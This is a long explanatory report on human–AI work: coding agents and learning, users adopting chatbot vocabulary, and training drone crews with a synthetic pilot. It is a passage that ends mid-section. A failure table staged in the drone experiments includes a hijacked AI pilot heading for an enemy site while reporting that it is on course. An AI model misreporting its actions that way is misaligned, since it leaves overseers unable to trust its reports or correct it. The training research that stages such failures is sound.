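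First use spread mainly through colleagues. In the analysis of Copilot CLI, the strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried the tool was use among people who reported to the same manager's manager. If more than a quarter of them had used it in the previous two weeks, the engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. Seniority and years at the company were much weaker predictors. Similar people tend to work together, so not all of this is influence, but developers often do learn about tools from colleagues.

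Engineers who already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of continuing to use it were 12% to 15% lower. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this was because they had a familiar tool to go back to.

A merged pull request shows that someone accepted a change, but not how big the change was, whether it was well made, whether anyone needed it, or how much reviewing it took. An engineer who splits one change into three triples her count. In METR's example, an engineer doubles her pull requests while the value of her work rises by 41%. The count can also understate what agents do. One Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, a job the engineer would never have taken on before. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent, and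 even a perfect measure of speed would leave out both value and spending.

### What happens to learning

A programmer who hands over a task may not learn what she would have learned by doing it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, and half had a chatbot that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

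The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls them mostly junior.

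The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
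| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix code averaged about 33%. Asking questions may protect learning, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions and done better anyway. The group with the best score had two people. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later.

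The experiment used GPT-4o in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people no longer have to think through each question they ask. Like METR, they struggled to keep people from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They had to switch to another recruitment platform and check recordings.

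In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), over 96% of respondents reported at least some learning benefit from AI, while 64% identified loss of skill as a problem. Both can be true if AI helps programmers learn new topics while the skills they already have weaken.

### Choices for a team

A team should delegate work that is much quicker to check than to do. If a task takes an hour by hand, an agent is worth using when

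$$t_{\text{brief}} + t_{\text{check}} + p_{\text{fail}} \times 60 < 60$$

with times in minutes, assuming that she does the task by hand if the agent fails. With ten minutes to write the brief, 20 to check the result and a 30% chance of failure, the expected time is 48 minutes. If the code is unfamiliar and checking takes 40 minutes, it rises to 68. This makes repetitive, well-specified code a good place to start, as it was for the robot engineers. Tests are less simple than they look, because an agent that misunderstands a task can write tests with the same mistake in them. A person should decide what the tests must prove.

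The amount of review should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Someone other than the agent's user should read every line that handles payments or deletes customer data, while a throwaway prototype may need only a quick look. Automatic checks should run on everything because they take little effort to run. Instruction files also deserve careful review, because one bad rule can affect every later task. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) recommends reviewing them like other code and running automatic checks on them. It also suggests that shared team conventions can help people understand code they didn't write.

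To keep their skills, programmers can try to find an error before asking the agent, and ask it to explain code they couldn't have written. When a programmer is learning a library the team will depend on, it is probably worth letting her do the first few tasks herself and ask AI questions as needed. Senior staff need training as well. In a study of only four engineers, Fares and Herbold found that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots for using the agent well. Given how agents spread at Microsoft, watching a colleague use one may be more persuasive than a course.

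Reviewers don't get more time when agents produce more code. Suppose a team merges 50 pull requests a week and spends half an hour reviewing each, for a total of 25 hours. If output rises by 24% to 62 pull requests, the team needs another six hours of review. Without those hours, either the average review shrinks to about 24 minutes or the queue grows by 12 pull requests a week. A team can watch for several signs of this problem, although each can also have a harmless cause.

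| Sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Pull requests wait longer for review | Holidays, or a few very large changes |
| Reviewers spend less time on each changed line | More repetitive code |
| More changes go in without comments or automatic checks | More small corrections to documentation |
| More merged changes need repair or removal within weeks | Better reporting of bugs |
| Nobody on the team can explain a recent change | The person who made it has left |

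If several of these appear together, the simplest response is to limit how many agent tasks each person can have open until the reviewers catch up.

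## How people change their language when they talk to AI

People sometimes choose their words for an AI system deliberately, as a programmer does when writing an instruction file for a coding agent. They also change their language without planning to. If a shop's chatbot calls a customer's parcel a "shipment", the customer may soon call it that too. *Linguistic accommodation* is the tendency of speakers to shift their wording or style in response to their conversation partner.

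People also copy each other's vocabulary, accent and grammar all the time, and there are two main explanations. One is that copying is automatic. Reading "shipment" makes the word easier to retrieve, so the customer is more likely to use it next, whoever wrote it. The other is that speakers choose language they think their partner will understand. The customer isn't sure the chatbot will recognize "parcel", but has seen it use "shipment". *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) adds a social motive, since using a different word could seem impolite.

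These explanations predict different behavior with computers. If accommodation is purely automatic, people should do it equally with a person and a computer. If they accommodate to help a partner they think is limited, they should do it more with a computer. If they accommodate to be polite, they have no reason to do it more with a computer than with a person.

### Experiments with computer partners

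Two people naming the same computer command choose the same word only 7% to 18% of the time, according to research cited in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996). Early systems understood few words, so it mattered whether users would adopt the system's vocabulary. Brennan had students ask a computer for facts missing from a small database. A hidden person played the computer, a method known as Wizard of Oz.

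A student might ask which college someone attended, and the computer would answer that "the school Aida attends is Williams". Students didn't need to switch words, because the computer had answered the question, but they still adopted its word at the next opportunity 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. When the computer first asked whether "college" meant "school", they adopted its word 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking.

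Brennan also varied how soon students had to mention the same thing again. An automatic effect should fade quickly, while a deliberate choice should last. After a delay, adoption fell from 72% to 59% in the typed experiment and from 87% to 59% in the spoken one. The effect faded but was still strong, so adoption is probably partly automatic and partly deliberate.

Branigan and colleagues describe a cleaner test, in which every participant's unseen partner was a program with scripted replies, but some participants believed it was a person. Participants typed the names of pictured objects for the partner. They named an object twice with the usual word, such as "bench", and saw the partner pick the right picture both times. The partner then used an unusual name, such as "seat". Participants who thought the partner was a computer switched to the unusual name 67% of the time, compared with 15%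 for those who thought it was a person.

In a related experiment, everyone knew their partner was a computer, but some people saw a start-up screen that said "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date, and others saw one that said "Advanced version" with a current date. The program behaved identically in both cases and made no mistakes, but people copied the "basic" version more.

Beliefs about the partner mattered less for sentence structure. After reading "the chef handing the swimmer the jug", people tended to write "the pirate showing the sailor the cake" instead of "showing the cake to the sailor". They did this equally whether they thought their partner was a human or a computer, except that they copied the supposed computer more when both sentences used the same verb.

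In the name experiments, the partner understood whatever people typed. *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent* (Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski, 2023) tested what happens when the partner doesn't. Students took turns with a simulated agent to order office supplies. The agent always used an item's less common name, such as "sofa" where most students would say "couch".

| What the student experienced | Used the less common name |
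|---|---|
| The agent never named the items first | 21.7% |
| The agent named them, and understood both names | 66.5% |
| The agent always understood its own name, and the common one half the time | 72.2% |
| The agent understood only its own name | 76.4% |

Seeing the agent use a word raised students' own use of it by about 45 percentage points, even when the common word would have worked. The agent's failures raised it by only another 10 points. Students also adapted almost immediately. Ostrand and colleagues suggest that people initially expect a conversational agent to understand very little.

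That expectation may be weakening. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes speakers as weighing the effort of choosing a wording against how well they think their partner will understand it. Under this model, people who believe that a chatbot understands almost any phrasing have less reason to borrow its words.

### Accommodation in real chatbot conversations

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured accommodation in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The measure is the chance that a reply uses a feature when the partner has just used it, minus the chance that a reply uses it at all:

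$$\text{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1)$$

Here $t$ is a feature, such as a negation like "not". $a^t$ is 1 if A's message contains the feature, and $b^t$ is 1 if B's reply does. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 messages, 40 of them with a negation. The user replies to each message, and 30 of the replies contain a negation. Of those 30, 16 respond to a message with a negation. The score is $16/40 - 30/100 = 0.10$. A score of zero would mean that the chatbot's negations made no difference.

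Blevins applied this to common nouns and to function words, such as pronouns and articles, and compared the English chats with two collections of conversations between people.

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| User to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| ChatGPT to user | .068 | .442 |
| Person to person, everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| Person to person, technical support | .020 to .022 | .103 to .104 |

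In English, users adapted their language to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, while ChatGPT adapted far more. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users in the other seven languages, including Spanish and Chinese, but there were no human comparisons in those languages. Blevins suggests that once a model writes coherently enough, people adapt to it unconsciously, as they do with each other.

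The comparison with human conversation is less secure than it looks, because the score depends on how often the partner uses the feature. The formula can also be written as

$$\text{Conv} = \bigl(1 - P(a^t=1)\bigr)\,\bigl[P(b^t=1 \mid a^t=1) - P(b^t=1 \mid a^t=0)\bigr]$$

In the example, the user writes a negation after 40% of the chatbot's messages that contain one and after about 23% of those that don't. If the chatbot used negations in 90 of its 100 messages and the user responded at the same rates, the score would fall from 0.10 to about 0.02. Most of ChatGPT's long replies probably contain an article and a pronoun, so users' scores on function words may understate how much they adapt. The English WildChat sample has about 15 times as much text per turn as the everyday dialogues. Long replies also give ChatGPT more chances to repeat a user's noun, which may explain some of its lead.

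The ChatGPT conversations are also old, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but other models have shown a similar tendency. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), sixteen open models continued dialogues written by people and often matched the previous speaker's style more closely than the original human reply had.

A newer experiment, *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), found little sign that users take on a chatbot's overall style. In it, 312 people asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 for directions on a map. Half had a warm, encouraging version and half had a curt one. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, and neither moved measurably towards its chatbot's style or its use of positive words. Users' language did correlate with the chatbot's on narrower features, such as numbers and personal pronouns, but the chatbot was also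 responding to the users, so the correlations can't show which was adapting to the other. The conversations lasted eight minutes at most, and people mainly wanted directions.

People may still write differently to chatbots from the start. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages that customers sent to human agents and to chatbots. A language model rated the messages to humans 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, with no significant difference in how informative they were. Customers who reached a human may have differed in other ways from those who reached a chatbot. The result is compatible with Blevins', because the convergence score subtracts a person's usual rate, so someone can be blunter with a chatbot throughout and still pick up its words as readily as a colleague's.

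### Do chatbots change how people speak to each other?

Accommodation can end with the conversation, so a community's language changes only if people carry the new words into conversations with each other and keep using them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this change in podcasts, and they later extended the work with recordings up to April 2026. They had GPT models edit texts written by people and identified the words the models used more often than the original writers had, with "delve" at or near the top of the list. They then tracked these words in 824,634 podcast episodes. They chose episodes that their software classed as unscripted, because someone reading from a script may be reading ChatGPT's words.

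To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose combined past use matched that of the word. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common than its synthetic control (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis for 28 dates before ChatGPT could have had any effect. In 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, they saw a pattern similar to that in the podcasts, although speakers often prepare such talks in writing.

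Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also found that words associated with AI became more common in unscripted speech, but they declined to name a cause. They compared 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Use of the 20 AI-associated words rose by about 23% overall, while use of their synonyms barely changed. Only five of the words rose significantly, and two ("crucial" and "realm") fell. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and that people may say "align" more because they are discussing AI alignment.

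They balanced the number of episodes from each podcast but not the number of words, and Lex Fridman's podcast grew from about 21% of the text to 31%. Some of the change in language could therefore also reflect his guests and topics.

Yakura and colleagues have the stronger case, because their synthetic controls and earlier test dates address the possibility that the words were already becoming more common. ChatGPT is the most likely cause of the change in science and technology podcasts. The evidence for speech in general is weaker, since "delve" rose by only 9% in a sample that covered all kinds of podcasts. Podcasts also can't show whether speakers picked up the words from chatbots, from text that someone else edited with AI, or from each other.

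An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that chatting with a bot can change people's word choice, at least for a few minutes. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people chatted with a bot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the bot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed a pattern in the bot's vocabulary.

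The increase in "delve" didn't last. By early 2026 it was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below in the general sample. People had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and some probably began to avoid it. Newer OpenAI models also use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common.

### Who has to change the most

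Speakers can pick up the word "showcase" with very little effort, but changing their accent so that a phone can recognize their speech is a much greater burden. Some people have to do this far more than others.

The usual measure of a speech recogniser's mistakes is the *word error rate*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the recogniser replaces, drops and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words the person said. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the recognisers struggled with pronunciation and rhythm more than with vocabulary.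 Choosing different words would not have solved the problem.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since those figures were published. Yakura and colleagues transcribed the podcasts they studied with a version of OpenAI's Whisper that has an error rate of about 5% across common English test sets. But Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, still found that Whisper was more accurate on native English accents than non-native ones, and on American accents than British or Australian ones. A low average error rate can hide a large gap between speakers. For example, a recogniser that gets 4% of words wrong for nine-tenths of speakers and 14% wrong for the rest has an average error rate of 5%.

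Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked African American users to keep diaries of their experiences with voice technology. Participants described changing how they spoke in order to be understood, and errors left them feeling that the technology was not made for people like them.

Text-based systems can impose a similar burden. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) warns that a system that responds only to certain patterns of politeness may disadvantage some users. Someone who makes requests indirectly, for example, might have to learn to phrase them as commands.

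Developers can do some of the adapting instead. Zhang and Yu trained a small model to identify what customers wanted, using messages that people had sent to human agents. Adding both terse and elaborate rewrites of those messages to the training data improved the model's accuracy on real chatbot messages by 2.9%. Adding only terse rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though chatbot users tend to write tersely. Rewriting customers' messages to suit the original model lowered accuracy by 1.9%. These differences are modest and come from one company's task, but they suggest that training a system on many styles works better than rewriting what users type.

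### Telling accommodation from a workaround

Users may copy a system's words out of habit or because their own words don't work. In *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, Parent and Eskenazi (2010) studied a year of transcribed calls to Let's Go, a telephone service for bus information in Pittsburgh. They found that callers picked up the system's vocabulary, and that when it changed, the callers' vocabulary changed too. In *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, Stoyanchev and Stent (2009) found that callers also adopted the system's way of giving times. They noted that such effects could make speech recognition more accurate, which gives designers good reason to encourage them. Brennan advised that a system should only say words it can also understand.

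But steering callers towards words that work can hide the ones that don't. Several differences can help a designer tell the two apart.

| Question | Harmless accommodation | Workaround for a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Would the user's own wording have worked? | Yes | No, or less often |
| When does the user change it? | After the system uses another word | After the system misunderstands |
| Who changes? | Most users | Mainly people the system understands poorly |
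| What if the system accepts both wordings? | Little changes | More people return to their own wording |

To address the last question, a designer could run an experiment modelled on the one by Ostrand and colleagues. Some users, chosen at random, would get a version that accepts both wordings, with a person correcting its errors behind the scenes if necessary. Any drop in copying would show how much of it was a workaround. In the office-supplies study, workarounds accounted for about 10 points of the copying, and the other 45 would have remained.

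Designers can do an easier check with existing records if they look at first attempts. Suppose 100 callers with each of two accents use a pharmacy's phone line, and 95 in each group succeed in ordering their medicine, so the system seems to work equally well for both. If 92 of the first group but only 75 of the second succeeded at the first attempt, then 3 people in the first group and 20 in the second succeeded only after repeating or rephrasing their request.

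Even experienced callers' first attempts can mislead a designer. Someone who learned last year that the system can't understand "tablets" now says "prescription" straight away, so the record shows no failure. The designer should test the system on new callers, or on recordings of people asking a human pharmacist for the same things.

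## Training people for teams that include autonomous agents

An artificial teammate's habits can spread through a whole team, just as a chatbot's wording can influence its user's. Suppose a drone's ground crew consists of a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, and the pilot is a computer program. If the program reports the drone's altitude only when asked, the photographer learns to ask, and she may also stop volunteering information to the navigator. Training each person separately to work with the program could easily miss this problem, because it involves how the crew members keep each other informed.

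A crew of three needs more than members who are good at their own jobs. Each member has to know who does what and give the others the information they need before they ask for it. When one member fails, the others have to notice and work around the failure.

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues have studied crews like this one in a drone simulator, where the task is to photograph targets on the ground. For each target, the navigator tells the pilot where to go and what limits apply. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good enough to move on. They communicate by text message.

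### What the synthetic pilot lacked

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes three experiments with these crews. In the first, all 20 crews had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a computer. Those crews liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload, but they also planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. The researchers attribute this to the belief that the pilot was a computer. However, the other crews had also seen their pilot in person beforehand, which may have helped them work together.

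The second experiment used a real program built on ACT-R, a software model of human thinking. Ten crews had the program as pilot, ten had an ordinary participant, and ten had a trained experimenter who asked for information at the right moments. The program could fly the drone and identify the information it needed, but it had little ability to work out what its teammates needed or when. It had trouble interpreting ambiguous messages, which sometimes made it malfunction.

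Crews with the program asked for information more often than they volunteered it. They matched the ordinary human crews on overall score and handling unexpected problems, but processed targets less efficiently. The experimenter's crews did best on all three measures. Some of their lead may have come from a more practised pilot, but the result suggested that one member who communicates well can improve a whole crew.

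### Learning who does what

The simplest way to teach people about an artificial teammate is to have them read about it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading with practice. Sixty people, most of them regular video game players, each flew a simulated aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another. Each pair had to identify targets and enemy weapons. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to send it near the weapons.

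Twenty people read a six-page document about the agent, 20 practised with it for one round, and 20 learned only how to give it commands. In the first two of four rounds, the two prepared groups were more likely to send the agent after weapons. The unprepared group then began to discover the same tactic, and average scores barely differed (1,287 for readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the unprepared group).

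Reading also made people cautious. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the agent, a strategy that typically earned about 1,300 points. They gave up the bonus for finishing early, because the agent could not identify every weapon in time by itself. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, though they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with guided practice and free experimentation.

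Early guidance probably helps people learn to work with an AI partner. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, taught people an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. People given early guidance on how to use the partner's help worked with it more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, and tended to score higher.

People can also learn a teammate's job through *cross-training*, in which team members temporarily switch roles. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah adapted this for a person and a robot in a 2013 experiment with 36 people. The person placed screws and the robot drilled them. They swapped roles during practice in a virtual environment, so the person could show the robot how she wanted the drilling done and see the work from the robot's position. A comparison group instead trained the robot by rating its actions.

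Pairs that had switched roles worked together more smoothly afterwards, and the people trusted the robot more. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes role-switching as a way to promote shared mental models. It may do so, but the gain could also come largely from a better-trained robot, because switching gave the robot a demonstration to learn from, which contains more information than a rating. Role-switching also takes more resources than a document, since it needs a job the person can do and usually a simulator.

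### Learning what to pass on

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a well-behaved pilot could teach a crew to communicate. The researchers trained 30 drone crews, each made up of two participants and a researcher posing as a synthetic pilot. Each crew had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, then five more 40-minute missions.

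Ten crews received ordinary training. Another ten received *coordination training*, in which they saw slides encouraging them to share essential information. The pilot set an example during practice by waiting 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending or requesting information that was due. The last ten received *calibration training*, which aimed to give them realistic expectations. Their slides included a warning that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it replied late, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again.

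From the second mission on, the crew faced failures that affected either the drone's equipment or the pilot, and had between five and a half and ten minutes to recover.

| Failure | What happens | How the crew can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot does not understand | It keeps asking for information it already has | Keep sending accurate information until it understands |
| Pilot uses the wrong settings | It flies at the wrong speed and altitude for the target | Notice the mistake and correct it |
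| Attackers hijack the pilot | It heads for an enemy site while reporting that it is on course | Alert an outside intelligence contact |
| Broken link | The photographer cannot message the pilot | Send messages through the navigator |
| Lost display | The photographer cannot see flight data | Get the data from a teammate's screen |

To measure how well crews anticipated each other's needs, the researchers counted messages:

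$$\text{anticipation ratio} = \frac{\text{messages giving information}}{\text{messages requesting information}}$$

A crew that sends 30 updates and makes 20 requests has a ratio of updates to requests of 1.5. A higher ratio suggests that people are supplying information before anyone has to ask, although a crew could also raise it by sending useless updates.

| Compared with ordinary training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
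|---|---|---|
| Anticipation ratio | Higher | No clear difference |
| Efficiency at targets | Higher | No clear difference |
| Recovery from equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Recovery from pilot failures | Better | No clear difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" at the end | No clear difference | Higher |

Coordination training was the more useful of the two, and it took no longer than ordinary training. The pilot's example seems to have changed how the two humans communicated, at least for the rest of the day. But the researchers had predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and that calibration training would help with pilot failures, and neither prediction came true. The benefit it had for pilot failures, which the researchers had not predicted, therefore needs to be replicated, especially as it rests on three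 such failures in each of ten crews.

Calibration training seems to have protected trust without improving recovery. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no clear effect even on trust. One reason recovery didn't improve is that only the pilot could fly the drone, so a crew that distrusted it had no alternative. Realistic expectations might help more in a team where people can take over the work. Higher trust also doesn't necessarily cause good teamwork. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, found that low-performing crews trusted the agent less, but crews may trust a pilot less because the mission is going badly.

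### Practising failures

Coordination training rehearsed the crew's normal routine, and Johnson and colleagues suggest this is why it didn't help with equipment failures. When the link between photographer and pilot broke, the crew needed a new route for its messages.

In *perturbation training*, a trainer deliberately disrupts the team's usual way of coordinating, for example by cutting a link, so that members practice finding other ways to work together. Earlier research found that this prepares all-human teams for new conditions. There is less evidence for teams that include autonomous agents, but Kumar and colleagues list a 2017 study with 48 people in which a robot also learned from the disruptions.

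Repeated exposure to failures may not be enough to teach a crew how to handle them. In the third experiment that Demir and colleagues describe, 20 crews flew ten missions, with failures from the second mission on. As the crews gained experience, they overcame more equipment failures but fewer pilot failures, and they coped poorly with a hijacking in the last mission. The experiment had no comparison group, and the later failures may have been harder.

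Staging failures also requires a realistic simulator, staff to trigger the failures and record the responses, and a lot of the team's time. Each crew in Johnson and colleagues' study took about seven hours, including the tests. An office team could try something simpler, such as replaying a finished project with one wrong figure planted in the agent's work and seeing who catches it.

### Reviewing the task afterwards

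A review lets a team learn from unplanned failures. The members pick a moment when the plan went wrong, and each says what they knew and what they expected the others to do. They compare these accounts with the message log, agree on one change, and try it on the next task. The log is particularly important with an AI teammate, because the AI's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

Bowers and colleagues interviewed participants after the last round, and the answers revealed problems that a review could catch. Some people had avoided the agent's automatic mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during a scored round. People without AI experience sometimes assumed that any learning algorithm keeps learning as it is used, but this agent followed fixed rules. A trainer could have corrected both problems in a few minutes. The interviews came too late to affect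 anyone's performance, and neither this study nor the drone experiments tested reviews as a form of training. Reviews are still worth trying because they take little time.

### When the teammate changes

A team may have just learned an agent's habits when the agent is replaced. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese report an experiment in which 60 people adapted to their AI teammates even when those teammates changed. They argue that designers should use this ability instead of expecting the AI to do all the adapting.

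People can also adapt in unhelpful ways, for example by leaving more of the work to the agent. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* describes a related experiment in which people's own performance could stop improving when an AI teammate took more control of shared resources over time. People could improve more when the AI gradually gave up control. This suggests that in training, the agent should do a lot at first and then less as the person gets better.

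These changes in performance did not consistently affect whether people accepted the AI. They accepted it when it used its influence to help with their personal goals, which could differ from the team's.

Experiments with the cooperative card game Hanabi show a similar gap between how well a team does and how much people like their teammate. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints, so each player has to work out what a partner means by a hint. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues paired people with a rule-based agent and with one trained through reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent.

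That preference depended partly on the agents available at the time. In a later experiment with 241 people, Siu, Peña and colleagues found that people preferred some learned agents to rule-based ones (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). The team's score was still only a weak predictor of how much people liked an agent. Obviously bad moves, such as throwing away a playable card, do put people off, according to earlier research cited in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026).

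A training course that makes people like an agent more may not improve the team's results. Liking still matters where people can choose whether to use the agent, because they may abandon one they dislike even if it would have helped them.

### Language models, and several agents at once

Much of the older training taught people to work around a program's poor language skills. In Demir and colleagues' third experiment, crews had a cheat sheet for writing to the pilot. Language models handle ordinary phrasing far better, so that part of the training is mostly obsolete.

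People still need to share information with the agent, since a model cannot use a fact that nobody has given it. Practising for failures is also still useful, but the failures should change. A pilot that keeps asking the same question is obviously confused. A language model may be more likely to fail like the pilot that accepted its instructions and then used the wrong settings, so trainees need practice at spotting confident mistakes.

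*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) notes that AI teammates have improved learners' results and team performance in recent studies, but that far fewer studies examine how they affect collaboration itself. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem, each working in one of three styles. About 60% were "cyborgs", who worked back and forth with the model throughout. Outcomes differed greatly between styles, but the consultants chose their own, so the differences may reflect the people more than the style. Assigning styles at random would show whether they are worth teaching.

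Directing several agents adds the problem of dividing one person's attention. If each agent works alone for $t_{\text{alone}}$ minutes and then needs $t_{\text{help}}$ minutes of attention, one person can keep at most this many busy:

$$N = 1 + \frac{t_{\text{alone}}}{t_{\text{help}}}$$

If each agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one person can manage five agents. But if one agent fails and takes 20 minutes to sort out, the other four will finish their work and sit idle. Programmers who run several coding agents face the same problem. Training should include practice in deciding which agent can wait and when to abandon a failing task.

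Some people struggle to divide their attention even with one agent. Seven of the 60 people in Bowers and colleagues' study gave the agent so many detailed commands that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed the round. Other participants never sent it a command. Overall, the amount of control people used had no significant effect on scores, so training everyone to intervene less would probably be a mistake. Trainers would do better to watch each trainee handle two agents, then add more only if she keeps up with her own work.

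### How to judge the training

Trainers should test people on failures they haven't practised. Suppose trained crews recover from 70% of the failures they rehearsed, and untrained crews recover from 50% of the same failures. If the figures for unfamiliar failures are 55% and 50%, only a quarter of the benefit has carried over. These tests need to be large, because reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 70% takes about 90 failures per group, even if the outcomes are independent. Johnson and colleagues had 30 pilot failures per group.

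A test with a new teammate shows whether people have learned teamwork or one agent's quirks. A crew trained to repeat messages until an AI pilot understands them would waste time if a new pilot understood the messages but flew to the wrong place. The test should include untrained people working with the same new agent, because the earlier training could make people do worse.

The last test should come weeks or months later and again include an untrained group that has had as much ordinary practice. In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, the unprepared group began to catch up after two four-minute rounds, so a test in the first round alone would have overstated the training's value. Demir and colleagues left one or two weeks between sessions in their third experiment, but every crew had the same training, so the results can't show how much of its benefit lasted.

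## Choosing whether the system or the user controls adaptation

Training changes people to suit a system. Designers can also change the system to suit each person, but then they have to decide who controls the changes. An *adaptive system* changes itself without waiting for an instruction, whereas an *adaptable system* lets its user change it. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) calls a design *mixed-initiative* if the system and the user share control. The table shows two ways of sharing control in an email program that files messages.

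| Form | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | Starts moving newsletters to a folder by itself |
| System proposes, user approves | Asks whether to move newsletters from now on |
| User sets limits, system acts within them | Files whatever it likes, except messages from colleagues |
| Adaptable | Follows a filing rule that the user wrote |

Supporters of adaptive systems want people to spend their time on their work instead of managing their tools. They can point to an early study of the UNIX operating system, in which people customised very little because it took time, was difficult and didn't interest them. An adaptive system helps people who never open the settings. It can also adjust when their work changes, whereas people who have customised a program once often don't do it again.

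Supporters of adaptable systems want simple, predictable tools that leave the user in charge. Someone who has arranged her own menu knows where everything is and why it is there. If the program rearranges it, she has to find out what changed, and she may not be able to stop it from happening again.

### Why the menu experiments disagree

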